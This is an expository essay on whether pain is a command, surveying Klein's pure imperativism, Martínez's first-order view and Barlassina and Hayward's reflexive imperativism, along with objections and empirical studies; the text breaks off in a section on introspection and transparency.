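# Is pain a command? Imperative content and the Lewis–Skyrms signalling account of pain

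## What it means to say that pain describes or commands

Imperativists in the philosophy of mind hold that pain, or at least its unpleasantness, is more like an order than a report. A sprained ankle, for example, aches, and it aches more when its owner stands on it. On the descriptive reading, the ache amounts to "there is damage here", an experience that represents the state of the ankle and may be accurate or inaccurate. *Review of Klein, Colin. What the Body Commands* (Bain 2017) uses the same example and attributes this reading to many theorists. On the imperative reading, the ache amounts to "keep weight off this", which the sufferer can obey or ignore but which can't be correct or mistaken.

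Observing how people with sprained ankles behave can't settle whether pain describes or commands, because both readings fit that behaviour. A person who believes that her ankle is damaged will normally rest it, and if she instead feels driven to rest it, she will normally conclude that it is damaged.

### Nociception, pain and unpleasantness

Nociception, the nervous system's detection and processing of harmful or potentially harmful stimuli, comes between the torn ligament and the ache. *Nociception versus Pain*, a web page of the University of California, San Francisco, lists some sensory neurons in the dorsal root ganglia, which lie alongside the spinal cord, as examples of nociceptive cells. Nociception can occur without pain, as when a surgeon cuts a patient under general anaesthesia. Pain can also occur where nobody can find a harmful stimulus. An amputee, for example, may feel pain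 in a missing leg.

The International Association for the Study of Pain distinguishes pain from activity in sensory neurons, and notes that pain cannot be inferred from that activity alone. Its 2020 definition describes pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling such an experience. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* that the definition ties pain to tissue damage but also allows pain without it, since a person can be in pain when an observer finds no damage. Whether or not this is a flaw in the definition, pain does sometimes occur without observable damage, which is a problem for the descriptive reading.

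The argument between imperativists and their opponents is about the felt ache. Neither side needs to deny that nociceptive neurons respond to damage.

The ache has a sensory side and an affective side. The sensory side includes where the ache is (in the ankle), whether it throbs or stabs, and how strong it is. The affective side is its unpleasantness. Philosophers call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state its valence. Martínez (2010), in *Imperative Content and the Painfulness of Pain*, cites experiments in which the two sides varied somewhat independently. In rats, it took less morphine to reduce the affective side than the sensory side, and Rainville and colleagues used hypnosis to change the two separately in people. Rats don't rate their pain, so the morphine result depends on inferring each side from their behaviour.

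Some patients say after a lobotomy, or on morphine, that they are still in pain but that it no longer bothers them. *Pain*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that these patients probably still feel the unpleasantness of their chronic pain but have stopped minding it, because they react in the usual way to a brief painful stimulus. Pain asymbolia is a better candidate for pain without unpleasantness. Patients with this rare condition say they feel pain but seem not to mind it, even when it comes from a fresh pinprick.

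### Three kinds of content

The content of a sentence, thought or experience is what it conveys. Someone who sees a red ball has an experience with the content that there is a red ball. Intentionalism is the view that how an experience feels depends on its content. Intentionalists disagree about how strong this dependence is, and some go as far as to say that the feel and the content are the same thing.

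Intentionalism has done well with perception. Martínez gives the case of someone lying in bed who seems to feel sand under her bare feet. An intentionalist can say that her state falsely represents sand, without positing anything sandy in her mind. In *Grahek-Style Imperativism*, Martínez also gives a strategic reason to favour the view. Explaining feelings directly in terms of nerve cells is daunting. Explaining how nerve cells come to have content, and then how content gives rise to feeling, looks more tractable, and several research programmes are already working on the first step.

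Until recently most intentionalists assumed that all content describes. Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, lay out the alternatives with the help of a door:

- "The door is closed" has indicative content. It states how things are, and it can be true or false.
- "The door is beautiful" has evaluative content. It can also be true or false, so evaluative content is a kind of indicative content, but it represents the door as good in some way.
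- "Close the door!" has imperative content. The person addressed can satisfy it or fail to, and it is neither true nor false.

An indicative content has correctness conditions, the ways the world has to be for the content to be true. An imperative content has satisfaction conditions, the ways the world has to be for someone to have carried out the order. Someone who obeys the order "Close the door" satisfies it but doesn't make it true. In *Pain as Reasons*, Martínez treats satisfaction conditions as a first approximation, because some ways of carrying out an order are better than others ("Fix my computer, and the sooner the better!").

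If the door is open, someone who has asserted that it is closed should take that back, but someone who has ordered another person to close it has nothing to take back, and the door should change instead. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Indicative contents have a mind-to-world direction of fit, because the mind should match the world. Imperative contents have a world-to-mind direction of fit, because the world should change to match the mind. Coninx, another philosopher of pain, explains imperativism in these terms, saying that a pain specifies how things should be, not how they are.

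Evaluative content is indicative, which matters because "This is bad" and "make this stop" are easy to confuse in ordinary life. Martínez and Barlassina point out that if evaluating something as good just meant having the content "More of this!", the evaluative theory would become a form of imperativism. There are therefore three distinct proposals about the ankle: that the ache represents a damaged ligament, that it represents the state of the ankle as bad, and that it directs the sufferer to do something about the ankle.

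Some philosophers deny that imperative contents exist. On the traditional view, "You will close the door" and "Close the door!" share a single content and differ only in force, that is, in what the speaker is doing with it. Martínez replies with an argument from reported speech. If John only predicted that Smith would go to the store, then "John told Smith that Smith will go to the store" is true and "John told Smith to go to the store" is false. So the two reports seem to attribute different contents to John, rather than the same content with a different force. This argument is about English grammar and shows little about pains. It doesn't have to show more, because Martínez thinks that most of what he later says about pain still holds if one speaks instead of a neutral content with imperative force.

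### Why pain gave intentionalists trouble

Intentionalists already had an account of the sensory side of pain. Michael Tye, the best known of them on pain, matched each kind of pain with a kind of bodily disorder. A twinge represents mild, brief damage, and a throbbing pain represents a disorder that pulses. An ache represents a region inside the body without sharp borders, which is why people find it hard to say exactly where an ache is. Two other facts about pain fit this account badly.

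One problem for the view that pain describes the body is that pain hurts, and its hurting doesn't seem to describe anything. When someone attends to how a red ball looks, she attends to the ball, but when she attends to how much her ankle hurts, she doesn't seem to find any property of the ankle, besides the damage, that the hurting depicts. David Armstrong, an earlier defender of the view that pain is perception, placed the hurting in the perceiver's reaction. On his account, she perceives a disturbance in her body, and this provokes an urgent desire for the perception to stop. But people want pains to stop because they hurt, whereas Armstrong explains the hurting by the desire. Martínez adds the counterexample of someone wired so that the sight of her own injured foot immediately makes her want to stop seeing it. She has the perception and the desire, but the seeing doesn't feel unpleasant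 in the way that pain does. Tye later answered that the experience also represents the damage as bad, which makes him an evaluativist.

The other fact is that we do not speak of hallucinated pains. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who reports seeing a dark discoloration on the back of her hand and feeling a sharp pain there. If a doctor then establishes that nothing is wrong with the hand, she will say that she only seemed to see a discoloration. She won't withdraw the claim about the pain, and she would be right not to. Conversely, if her hand is injured but a painkiller has fully worked, she has the damage and no pain. If pain is a perception of damage, a pain in a healthy hand ought to count as a kind of illusion. Yet it would be false to tell an amputee with phantom-limb pain that she isn't really in pain, and she could reasonably be outraged.

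In *A Summary of the Imperative Content Strategy*, Martínez sketches how imperative content would avoid both difficulties. A hallucination is an inaccurate experience, but orders are neither accurate nor inaccurate, so if the hurting of a pain consists in imperative content, no one could hallucinate it. The hurting would also describe nothing, which explains why it seems to push us, as an order does, rather than describe anything. On this view, critics who found no content in the hurting had looked only for indicative content.

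The argument from hallucination is weaker than it first appears. In the comments under Martínez's summary, Eric Thomson objected that Martínez had chosen the wrong comparison. "See" is a success verb, so nobody sees a monkey unless there is a monkey. The right comparison for "feel a pain" is "have a visual experience", and a person who hallucinates a monkey does have a visual experience of one. Martínez answered that we still need to know why ordinary talk about pain has no counterpart to "see". That's fair, but one explanation is that pain is awful whether or not anything is wrong with the ankle, so the sufferer cares about the experience more than about what it represents. A descriptive theorist can accept all of this, but she still has to explain why pain is awful, which was the other problem.

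Pain's awfulness can't fully explain why people don't speak of hallucinated pains. They don't speak of hallucinated tickles either, and tickles and tingles are sometimes neutral, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes. This is a problem for the descriptive theorist's explanation, and also for Martínez's, because he attributes the absence of hallucination to imperative content but finds such content only in pleasant or unpleasant sensations. An imperativist who also gave imperative content to neutral bodily sensations could more easily explain the absence of hallucinated tickles.

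Imperativists can also accept that something is wrong in phantom limb pain. Martínez allows that the sensory side of pain is descriptive, so the amputee does hallucinate events in a leg that isn't there, even though she doesn't hallucinate the hurting. Klein thinks that pain has no descriptive side. For him the fault is that an order to protect a leg presupposes that there is a leg, so the amputee is under an order she can't carry out.

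### Three questions under one name

Colin Klein's *An Imperative Theory of Pain* (2007) was the first explicit imperative theory of pain. Klein built on Richard Hall's idea that an itch has the content "Scratch here!" and hunger the content "Eat something!", although Hall's article didn't come out until 2008. Martínez published his version in 2011, having worked it out before he read Klein or Hall. Bain first used the name "imperativism" the same year. Klein and Martínez give both of their formulas in a joint paper on degrees of pain. Martínez thinks a pain has a content like "See to it that this bodily state does not exist!", while in Klein's later work the content is "Protect this body part (in this manner)!"

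The two theories differ in more than wording, because they began as answers to different questions. Klein asks what makes a state a pain rather than an itch or hunger. In *Pain vs Suffering*, he says explicitly that he is not offering a theory of suffering. He observes that mild hunger isn't unpleasant but still moves people to eat, and he thinks pain moves people in the same way, through its imperative content rather than through feeling bad. Coninx also leaves unpleasantness aside, because many states besides pain are unpleasant.

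Martínez (2011) uses imperative content to explain what makes pain unpleasant. In his theory, the unpleasantness consists in the pain's imperative content, while the pain's location and quality belong to its ordinary descriptive content.

Martínez and Barlassina want to explain valence, which is what makes any mental state pleasant or unpleasant, such as a backache or the taste of an apple. They set Klein's theory aside because it covers only pain. Peter Carruthers, their main evaluativist opponent, also wants a theory of all valence.

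A philosopher can be an imperativist about pain without being one about its unpleasantness, or vice versa. She could hold with Klein that the ache in an ankle is a command to protect it, and with Carruthers that the ache's unpleasantness represents the state of the ankle as bad. Evidence about the pleasure of eating apples bears on theories of valence but not on Klein's theory of pain. Pain and unpleasantness are harder to separate for anyone who accepts the IASP definition, which makes unpleasantness part of pain. Klein has to depart from that definition because he allows for pains that are not unpleasant.

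Readers disagree about whether Klein has a theory of what makes pain bad. Carruthers, in *On Valence*, reports that Klein explicitly lacks one. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to him the view that pain's unpleasantness is a further command, at the level of the whole person, about the command the body has issued.

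## Klein's view that pain is an order to protect the body

Klein (2015) argues in *What the Body Commands* that a pain is a command to protect part of the body and that it has no other content. As far as he knows, nobody else holds the view in this pure form. His theory of pain is detailed, but he offers only a tentative suggestion about why pain hurts.

Klein came to this view by asking what pain does for an animal. In a Brains Blog post about his book, he argues that a pain that only signalled damage would be maladaptive, because an animal could always ignore it. He thinks pain is already part of the solution to the problem that caused it. The ache of a broken ankle, for example, keeps a person from putting weight on it, so the ankle heals.

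### Pain among hunger, thirst and itch

A body has to keep its water, salt, temperature and much else within limits, a process called homeostasis. Much of this happens automatically, but some of it requires the animal to act, for example by eating. Klein calls the feelings that prompt these acts "homeostatic sensations": hunger, thirst, itch, breathlessness, the need to urinate, and feeling too hot or too cold. Each one motivates a particular type of act, which normally removes the threat that caused the feeling.

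A reflex would be a cruder way of doing the same job. Klein imagines an animal that is hungry and thirsty while a lion is at the berry bushes. The animal does best to drink at the river first and come back for the berries, even if it is hungrier than it is thirsty. It can do this because its hunger and thirst are conscious, so it can rank them and plan around them.

A mere report would have the opposite fault. An animal that only registered that it was short of food could ignore the shortage, whereas hunger persists after the animal has put off eating. Bain explains in his review that this is also how Klein distinguishes these sensations from desires. A hungry person has some choice about when to eat and a little about how, but hunger doesn't leave open whether to eat. Klein compares these sensations to what people say when they carry furniture together, where "Drop your end!" works better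 than a description of the problem.

He also thinks these sensations carry little information about their causes. He was astonished to learn that the feeling of suffocation comes from a build-up of carbon dioxide rather than a lack of oxygen. Someone gasping for air can't tell this from the feeling and doesn't need to, since she should breathe either way. But carbon dioxide is a single cause, and a descriptive theorist could say that the feeling represents it whether or not the sufferer knows this. Itch is a better example for Klein, because many different things cause it and all they have in common is that scratching deals with them. He and Martínez think that diverse causes with a common response make a signal imperative.

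Klein finds the same pattern in pain. A hand hurts when a fire burns it, and starts to hurt before that, as it gets close. Muscles ache during a run, and a sprain aches for weeks while it heals. In his best example, he is halfway through a set of deadlifts when his lower back starts to hurt. He can't tell whether he has injured it, is about to injure it or is only tired, but he is sure he should stop and rest. Theorists who say that pain represents a "disturbance" can apply that word to all these cases, but Klein considers this a fudge.

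The deadlift doesn't refute them, because a vague report ("something is wrong in your back") would leave him equally unsure of the cause. Klein therefore has to rely more on his argument from biology. People who can't feel pain tend to die young, and he attributes this less to dramatic injuries than to small ones that never heal, because nothing makes these people rest. He notes in *Imperatives, phantom pains, and hallucination by presupposition* (2011) that they care about their bodies and can reason about avoiding damage, so he concludes that they lack a source of motivation. But they also lack a constant source of information about small strains, and we can't tell from the early deaths alone which loss does the harm.

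Klein's account of what pain motivates follows P. D. Wall's work on painless injury. In emergencies, people and animals often feel no pain from serious wounds until later. Klein argues that this is because pain mostly keeps an animal from acting. That is dangerous when it needs to find help, so the pain system shuts down until the animal is safe. The rest of the time, pain makes the animal protect the part that hurts.

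Bain doubts that pain is for recuperation, since someone whose skin hurts under a scalding shower jumps out to defend herself, not to recover. "Protect" is broad enough to cover both, but a critic can fairly ask whether it is too vague about how pain makes people respond, just as "disturbance" may be too vague about what causes pain. In a comment on Klein's post, a physical therapist with ten years in chronic pain clinics asked whether back pain motivates rest or rehabilitation exercises, and added that rest often helps to make pain chronic. Klein agreed that the long-term effects of pain depend on people's beliefs and circumstances, and said that he had concentrated on the immediate effects.

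### What the command contains

In *Imperativism*, on The Brains Blog, Klein says every pain is a specific command of the form "Keep B from E (with priority P)!" B is a body part, which accounts for where the pain is; E is a type of action, which accounts for its quality; and P is a ranking, which accounts for its intensity. On this view, the pain of a broken ankle is a command to keep the ankle from bearing weight, and the pain of a burned arm is a command to keep a patch of skin from contact.

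This view replaced a simpler one from 2007, in which Klein held that a pain is an order to stop doing something. Bain (2011) criticises that earlier version in *The Imperative View of Pain*. The earlier version fits ankle pain but not kidney pain, because nobody can voluntarily stop using a kidney. Klein now points out that people can protect a part of the body they can't voluntarily control.

The command is also a standing one, so obeying it doesn't cancel it. Scratching an itch usually stops it, but an ankle goes on aching when its owner rests it, which would be odd if rest had fully carried out the order. Fulkerson, in a review of *What the Body Commands*, explains the idea with a general who points to a bridge on a map and orders a commander to protect it from infantry. The order stays in force until further notice, whether or not anyone is attacking the bridge.

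"Pure" means that pain has no descriptive content on top of the command. The command may presuppose facts about the body, as a phantom pain presupposes a limb, but it doesn't state them. Hall, and Martínez in his 2011 theory, add a descriptive element, and Klein admits that such hybrids have more explanatory resources and fit better with the usual scientific picture of pain. He defends the pure view partly because defending a simple theory often reveals unexpected resources, but mainly because he thinks it works.

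Location is the easier test for Klein's view. He takes the places a command can mention from the body schema, the mind's map of the body for guiding action. Fulkerson objects that this reintroduces description, but Klein can answer that an order may mention a toe without asserting anything about it. Fulkerson also complains that Klein says little about how an order to protect a toe makes something hurt *in the toe*, which is harder to answer. Bain reports that Klein ties felt location to where the pain directs the sufferer's attention and care. Bain replies that hunger should then be felt in the mouth. In *Imperativism and Pain Intensity*, Klein and Martínez at least distinguish pain from hunger, which they hold commands eating and not an action directed at a particular body part.

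Differences in how pains feel are a bigger problem for Klein. He says that the sharp pain from a stove commands you to pull your hand away quickly, while the later dull ache commands you to treat it gingerly. He takes a throbbing pain to be a command that comes and goes. But Fulkerson has had two bee stings on the same big toe, each with a different mixture of itching, burning and shooting pain, and he can't think what different actions they could have commanded. Klein could reply that the commands specify actions in more detail. Bain objects that very specific commands would leave no room for deciding how to obey them, and Klein had counted that flexibility as an advantage of pain over reflexes. Kononova (2025), in *The Intentional Content of Homeostatic Drives*, accepts that pain belongs with hunger, thirst and itch, but concludes that pure imperativism has particular trouble with how these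 states feel in the body.

The theory is most developed in its account of pain's intensity. The philosophers Brian Cutter and Michael Tye had objected that "(Please) stop that bodily disturbance" and "Stop that bodily disturbance!!!" have the same content and differ only in urgency. If mild and severe pains differ in the same way, they argued, then they don't differ in content, and the imperativist has abandoned intentionalism. Klein and Martínez reply that the two sentences differ in politeness. To show that intensity can belong to content, they model a command as a pair ⟨W, ≽⟩. W is the set of possible worlds in which someone carries out the command, and ≽ ranks all possible worlds from better to worse.

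The ranking is also useful outside the theory of pain. "Raise money for Oxfam!" can mean "raise any amount" or "the more the better". The same worlds satisfy both readings, so only the ranking distinguishes them. In the simplest case, one command is more intense than another if worlds in which the first is carried out at the expense of the second come higher in both rankings. For example, a severe toothache would be more intense than a sore finger if tending the tooth came above tending the finger in both rankings.

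Comparing the intensity of two commands with the same satisfaction conditions requires a third command. Suppose a pastor and a prophet both order a woman to repent, the sooner the better, and she has also been ordered to move her car out of a fire lane. The pastor would let her move the car first and the prophet wouldn't, so the prophet's command is more intense, provided that no other comparison goes the opposite way. The model also allows one pain to be twice as intense as another. This is the case if the first command ranks its own satisfaction as equal to *n* units of some good, and the second ranks its own as equal to 2*n* units, which makes the second twice as intense.

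This ranking answers Cutter and Tye's objection that a pain's intensity can't be part of its content. But an opponent could still say that the toothache outranks the sore finger *because* it hurts more. The ranking would then follow from the intensity and couldn't explain it.

### Headaches, cramps and phantom limbs

Protecting a sprained ankle helps it, but protection usually doesn't help with a headache, menstrual cramps or much cancer pain. In The Brains Blog's *Imperativism* post on counterexamples, Klein replies that these pains still have an obvious imperative content. A headache is a command to protect the head, even if that does little good. He considers it a misfire, which any evolved system will sometimes produce. He suggests that pain from a brief shortage of blood may help to regulate exertion in hard-working muscles, and that development may have spread the same receptors to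 the head, where they are less useful.

Coninx (2020) argues in *Pain Experiences and Their Link to Action* that headaches and gut pains are too common to be misfires. A system that errs on the side of caution would misfire often, but Klein himself rejects that explanation because pain is such a burden on the animal. She also argues that these pains do help, though not by keeping the head or the gut from some type of action, as Klein's formula requires. People with bowel cramps curl up, massage the belly or warm it, and the cramps ease. Migraine sufferers keep still and avoid light and noise, while people with cluster headaches become restless. Klein could allow commands such as "warm your belly", but then cramping pains in different places would command different things, and he would lose his account of pain quality.

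Coninx also objects that some states that aren't pains seem to have the same content as pain. A person who touches nettles pulls her hand back, and so does a person who sees a dangerous spider on her hand. Both movements protect the hand and need no deliberation. Klein accepts that some emotions are imperative, so he needs to explain how the command in fear differs from the command in pain. He might say that fear commands the person to get away from the spider, but Coninx replies that the sting could just as well command her to get away from the nettles.

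Fulkerson extends the point to foul smells, glaring lights and bitter tastes, which have varied causes and prompt fairly uniform responses, so we could describe them as commands too. If any motivating state can be described as a command, the description is trivial. A commenter on the blog had asked Klein for rules for deciding what content a sensation has. Klein answered that one looks at its function, the evidence and the ways it breaks down, and tries to tell a coherent story overall. That method is reasonable, but Coninx also used it and reached a different account of headaches.

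Klein's view handles phantom limb pain better. When Maura Tumulty objected that nobody can obey an order to protect a missing limb, he replied that people can receive an order they know is impossible and still feel moved to try. Friends who had been in the army told him that this was one of the nastier features of boot camp. His reply requires the content of pain to be a real imperative. Someone without a hand can understand the order "Protect your hand!", but telling them "You ought to protect your hand" would be bizarre if "ought" implies "can".

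Klein also thinks that commands nobody can satisfy explain some of the psychological harm of chronic pain. Underwood-Lee (2016), who reviewed *What the Body Commands* and has a chronic condition, found this part of the book undeveloped. She noted that Klein often returns to the example of a broken ankle, an injury that heals.

### What gives a body the authority to command

An order normally moves people only if they accept the authority of the person who gives it. Klein therefore needs to explain why anyone should accept orders from her own body. Drawing on the political philosophy of Hobbes, H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz, he says that a person relates to her body roughly as a citizen relates to the state. She accepts it as a practical authority, meaning that she treats its commands as reasons to act.

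A commenter named Assaf pointed out a difference between pain and orders. A soldier who realizes that an order is illegal, or that the commander isn't thinking clearly, is no longer motivated to obey it. Someone running from a wolf on a bad ankle may be certain that she should ignore the ankle, but she limps anyway. Assaf compared an order to a commander telling a soldier to jump from a plane, and pain to the commander pushing him out.

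Klein answered that people accept or reject a source of commands, not each command separately. They accept the body as a source because they care about it prior to any reflection, and there are good biological reasons why they can't argue themselves out of caring. He allowed that some experienced meditators and chronic pain patients may be able to do something like that. The same answer explains Fulkerson's example of the burn of hot peppers, which doesn't go away when the eater reminds herself that it is harmless, because she still cares about her mouth.

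Klein also uses care to explain pain asymbolia. He thinks that patients with this condition feel pain but have stopped caring about their bodies, so pain's commands no longer motivate them. *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain* (Duval and Klein, 2025) still defends the claim that they are in pain. Frédérique de Vignemont offered empirical counterexamples to the link between pain and bodily care, and Klein replied in *Pain, care, and the body* that they were weak.

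Bain asks what it means to "accept" the body's authority. If it means only being disposed to obey, saying that people obey their pains because they accept the body's authority explains very little. If it means taking the body's commands to be reasons, infants and animals may not be capable of it, yet pain motivates them too. Klein's appeal to care offers a third option, since an animal might care about its body without having any idea of a reason. But care has little to do with the authority of a state or an officer, and the more Klein relies on it, the less the comparison with commands adds to his account.

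Klein says that a fire alarm is an imperative even for someone who stays in the building and ignores it. So being an imperative isn't enough to make a signal hard to ignore, which is the same objection he raised against mere reports of damage. A report of damage would also be hard to ignore for someone who cared about her body. Klein can still claim that a command specifies what to do, so the sufferer doesn't have to work it out.

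Underwood-Lee worries instead that "the body commands" separates the body from the self. Bain (2011) suggests a less dualist reading, on which the commands come from subpersonal modules, mechanisms within a person that work below the level of her thoughts. This removes the second self but makes talk of authority more strained, because a citizen can have reasons for recognising a government, while it's unclear what would count as recognising a module.

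### Why pain hurts, if commands don't

Klein's view, as described so far, doesn't explain why pain feels bad, and he doesn't think it should. Early in the book he says he isn't offering a theory of suffering, but he suggests one in the last chapter, so readers disagree about whether he has one.

Klein first separates pain from suffering by what each motivates people to do. In *Pain vs Suffering*, the pain in his ankle motivates him to protect the ankle, while the suffering motivates him to get rid of the pain. Morphine would get rid of the pain, but if he then kept exercising, he would make the ankle worse. He also argues that each can occur without the other. Loneliness can hurt without being a pain, and someone who feels a slight pain from sitting too long shifts in her chair without suffering. He quotes R. M. Hare's observation that most people could draw a needle gently across their skin,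 feel pain and not dislike it.

Critics read the mild cases differently. Bain says that mild pains may simply be mildly unpleasant. The physical therapist who commented on Klein's posts doubted that a sensation too weak to bother anyone is a pain. Fulkerson says that even a clean separation would be compatible with the ordinary view that pain is a composite, since the parts of a composite can often vary independently. Klein's examples make it plausible that something can prompt a person to shift in her chair without making her suffer, but whether it counts as a pain depends partly on how we use the word.

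Klein tentatively explains suffering as a second command. When a person injures her ankle, her body commands her to protect it, and she commands herself not to have the pain. Bain calls this combination "double imperativism". On this account, the hurting consists in the second command, and the pain itself is no worse than any other command.

Klein gives several reasons why people would issue such a command. Pains capture attention and distract people from what they are doing. Drawing on Elaine Scarry's and David Sussman's work on torture, he also suggests that pains can threaten a person's sense of being in charge of her own actions. Bain's review also mentions natural selection and the association of pain with negative emotions. Bain objects that if intrusive motivation provokes the second command, other felt urges should be unpleasant too, yet the urge to stop at the edge of a cliff seems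 neutral, and some urges are pleasant. Klein could reply that intrusiveness is only one of several causes, but he would then have to say which of the others is missing at the cliff edge. He also admits that he still needs to think about how his explanation applies to very young children and animals, whose sense of agency may be too slight for a pain to threaten.

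## Unpleasantness as a command about the body or about the experience itself

Klein tentatively explains why pain hurts by proposing a second command, directed at the pain. Other imperativists, who focus mainly on the hurting, agree that it consists in a command but disagree about what the command concerns. Martínez thinks it concerns the body, a view now called first-order imperativism. Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward, who are reflexive imperativists, think it concerns the unpleasant experience itself. Taking an aspirin shows the difference, because it removes the pain without changing the injury.

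### A command to repair the body

In *More of me! Less of me!*, Barlassina and Hayward (2019) illustrate Martínez's theory with the example of George, who has his right hand under scalding water. The descriptive part of his experience has the content "There is a burning disturbance in your right hand", and the part that makes it unpleasant has the content "See to it that the disturbance in your right hand does not exist!" George's pain can move him without any prior desire because its imperative content directs him to act, whereas the sight of an apple makes someone reach for it only if she already wants an apple.

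Martínez uses the schema "Stop that *x* bodily disturbance!" to explain what all painful experiences have in common, where *x* can be anything from a bruised finger to an ulcerated stomach. Pains from heat and cold resemble each other more closely because their *x* covers only disturbances caused by abrupt changes in temperature. He also needs to distinguish pain from fear, since people can fear for their bodies too. He tentatively suggests that the pain of a cancer has the content "Stop my cancer!", while fear of it has the content "May my cancer not cause further disturbances!"

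Martínez applies the same idea to pleasures and emotions, so that enjoying chocolate involves a command to get more chocolate. Barlassina and Hayward raise three problems for this extension:

- Mild hunger moves people to eat without feeling bad, as Klein noted, and it needn't feel good either. A command about the world therefore isn't enough to make a state pleasant or unpleasant.
- A depressed woman who spends the day in bed wants to stop feeling miserable and wants nothing else. Martínez could say that her misery commands her to do nothing. But people with depression seem to lose their urges, rather than having their usual urges and a stronger one to stay still.
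- Agonising hunger directs a person to get more of something, as enjoying chocolate does, but it is horrible. If Martínez rewords its command as "Stop having an empty stomach!", the choice between "get more" and "get less" looks arbitrary, and it can't explain the difference between feeling good and feeling bad.

None of these is about pain. Martínez leaves pleasure and depression for separate treatment, and someone could accept his account of pain but prefer a different account of misery.

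### "Less of me!"

Barlassina and Hayward's other objection is that a command about the body doesn't explain everything people do about pain. A command to deal with a cavity explains why someone in excruciating pain would call the dentist, but not why she would take painkillers, try to distract herself, or smoke marijuana.

Klein's second command does target the pain, but they think it fails to explain unpleasantness on either of two readings. On the first, the second command is what feels bad. It then directs the sufferer to get rid of the pain, which isn't unpleasant on this reading, rather than the command, which is. On the second, the pain feels bad because a separate command targets it. By the same reasoning, a sensation should feel good whenever someone has an urge to have it. But smokers often have an urge to feel smoke at the back of the throat while they are feeling it, and the sensation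 can still be neutral or nasty.

They therefore make the command part of the experience it targets. George's unpleasant experience, U, combines the description of his hand with a command, K, whose content is "Less of the experience of which K is a part!", which amounts to "Less of U!" A pleasant experience, P, contains the command "More of P!" In *Beyond good and bad* (2020), Barlassina adds that these commands concern a type of experience and not only the present instance. But if imagining the taste of pizza is pleasant and commands more of the same type, it is unclear why anyone would order a pizza instead of continuing to imagine one. Barlassina answers that the decision-making system counts real and imagined tasting as the same type, but someone choosing dinner has to choose something on the menu.

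The view covers every pleasant or unpleasant state. Orgasms and happiness share a command but differ in all their other components. Some misery may consist of the command alone, which would explain why it doesn't seem to be about anything. Barlassina and Hayward support this with a patient whom Ploner and colleagues described in 1999, a 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged the brain areas that process bodily sensation. The researchers heated his skin with a laser. On his right hand, he felt a pinprick-like pain from 200 millijoules. On his left hand, he felt no pain even at 600 millijoules, but from 350 he reported something "clearly unpleasant" that he wanted to avoid. He couldn't describe its quality, location or intensity, and he rejected every word on a list that included "warm", "burning" and "slight pain".

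This is awkward for Klein, because there seems to be no sensation for a second command to target. It is less awkward for Martínez, who can say that the patient had lost the description but kept the command. He would still have to explain how a command to stop a disturbance could leave the disturbance's location so unclear.

In *Valence*, Barlassina also argues from studies of rats. After damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala, rats still respond to salt with facial expressions that suggest pleasure, but he reports that they reject solutions of more than 0.2 per cent sodium chloride. If their pleasure had the content "More salt!", they should want the salt. He proposes that it has the content "More of me!" and that the injury stops this command from making them eat. But an injury could block "More salt!" in the same way. The evidence also comes from two studies, and the rats that rejected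 salt may not have had the same injury, since the title of that study refers to "central gustatory lesions".

In *Loopy regulations* (2019), Barlassina and Hayward argue that only their view can explain how feelings regulate themselves. The pleasure of morning coffee leads to another sip, which brings more pleasure. A command to drink more coffee would also have this effect, so the example doesn't favour their view unless the drinker wants the pleasure rather than the coffee.

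### Drinking milk for a harmless burn

Barlassina first uses the case of a hot pepper against evaluativists, who hold that an unpleasant state represents something as bad. Someone eats the pepper, and it burns so much that she runs to the fridge and drinks a litre of milk, even though she knows her mouth is undamaged. He argues that if the burn were a report of bad damage in her mouth, knowing that the report was false should have stopped her.

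His own explanation is that the burn has the content "Less of this sensation!" Her decision-making system selects drinking milk as a way to carry out the command. Knowing that her mouth is fine makes no difference, because the command is about the sensation and not the state of her mouth.

A command to make sure her mouth isn't damaged would be pointless, because she already knows that it isn't and the milk does nothing more to protect it. The command wouldn't be false, since commands are neither true nor false. First-order imperativists therefore have to explain why she drinks the milk, as with the aspirin, by something other than the content of the pain.

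In *Imperative Transparency* (2021), Martínez points out that pains often make insistent demands that the sufferer can't meet or has already dealt with. They also take up attention, and chronic pain often leads to insomnia and depression. Martínez compares such pains to spam and considers it reasonable to silence them. Barlassina and Hayward object that, on this view, people would take painkillers only after deciding that they could do nothing more for the body. In their own experience, they usually take a painkiller first and call the dentist only if a toothache persists.

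Martínez replies that people can avoid an experience quickly and without reasoning about it, even when the experience doesn't command its own removal. He draws on studies of "experiential avoidance", in which people try to escape their own thoughts, feelings or perceptions. Stormark and colleagues (1997) presented alcoholics and a control group with drinking cues. The alcoholics paid more attention to the cues at first, then shut them out. Tolin and colleagues (1999) found that participants with a spider phobia spent less time than controls looking at pictures of spiders, and participants with a phobia of blood, injections and injuries spent less time looking at pictures of injuries. Wieser and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern in people prone to social anxiety. Other research suggests that the people most prone to this avoidance are the least aware of their own anxiety, so their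 avoidance probably isn't deliberate.

Martínez infers that quick avoidance of pain doesn't show that pain commands its own removal, since nobody concludes from these results that seeing a spider has the content "Less of this seeing!" But people with a spider phobia presumably find the pictures frightening, and fear is unpleasant. Barlassina and Hayward can say that the fear commands less of itself, so these experiments don't favour either side.

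Research on pain patients is more directly relevant. Lethem and colleagues (1983) distinguished patients who treat pain as a temporary nuisance while they recover from patients who mainly try to avoid pain, and who suffer physically and psychologically as a result. Later studies found that the avoiders tend to be more anxious. People answering the standard questionnaire report, for example, whether they take medication as soon as pain comes on. Martínez concludes that getting rid of the pain isn't everyone's first motivation, and that when it is, anxiety explains it better than the content of the pain does.

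These findings are consistent with Barlassina and Hayward's view, since they claim only that unpleasantness provides some motivation to end the experience. Other aims can outweigh that motivation, as when a marathon runner keeps going. A patient who puts up with pain to recover may still want it to stop. A link between anxiety and avoidance is also weak evidence about why a calm person takes an aspirin for a headache. Martínez has to rely on the comparison with spam to explain that case.

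### What people find when they attend to a pain

Barlassina and Hayward are confident that pain is about itself largely because of what they find in introspection. Martínez thinks they have misinterpreted what they find. Philosophers call seeing transparent because someone who attends to how a red ball looks finds only the ball, but pain had seemed to be an exception.

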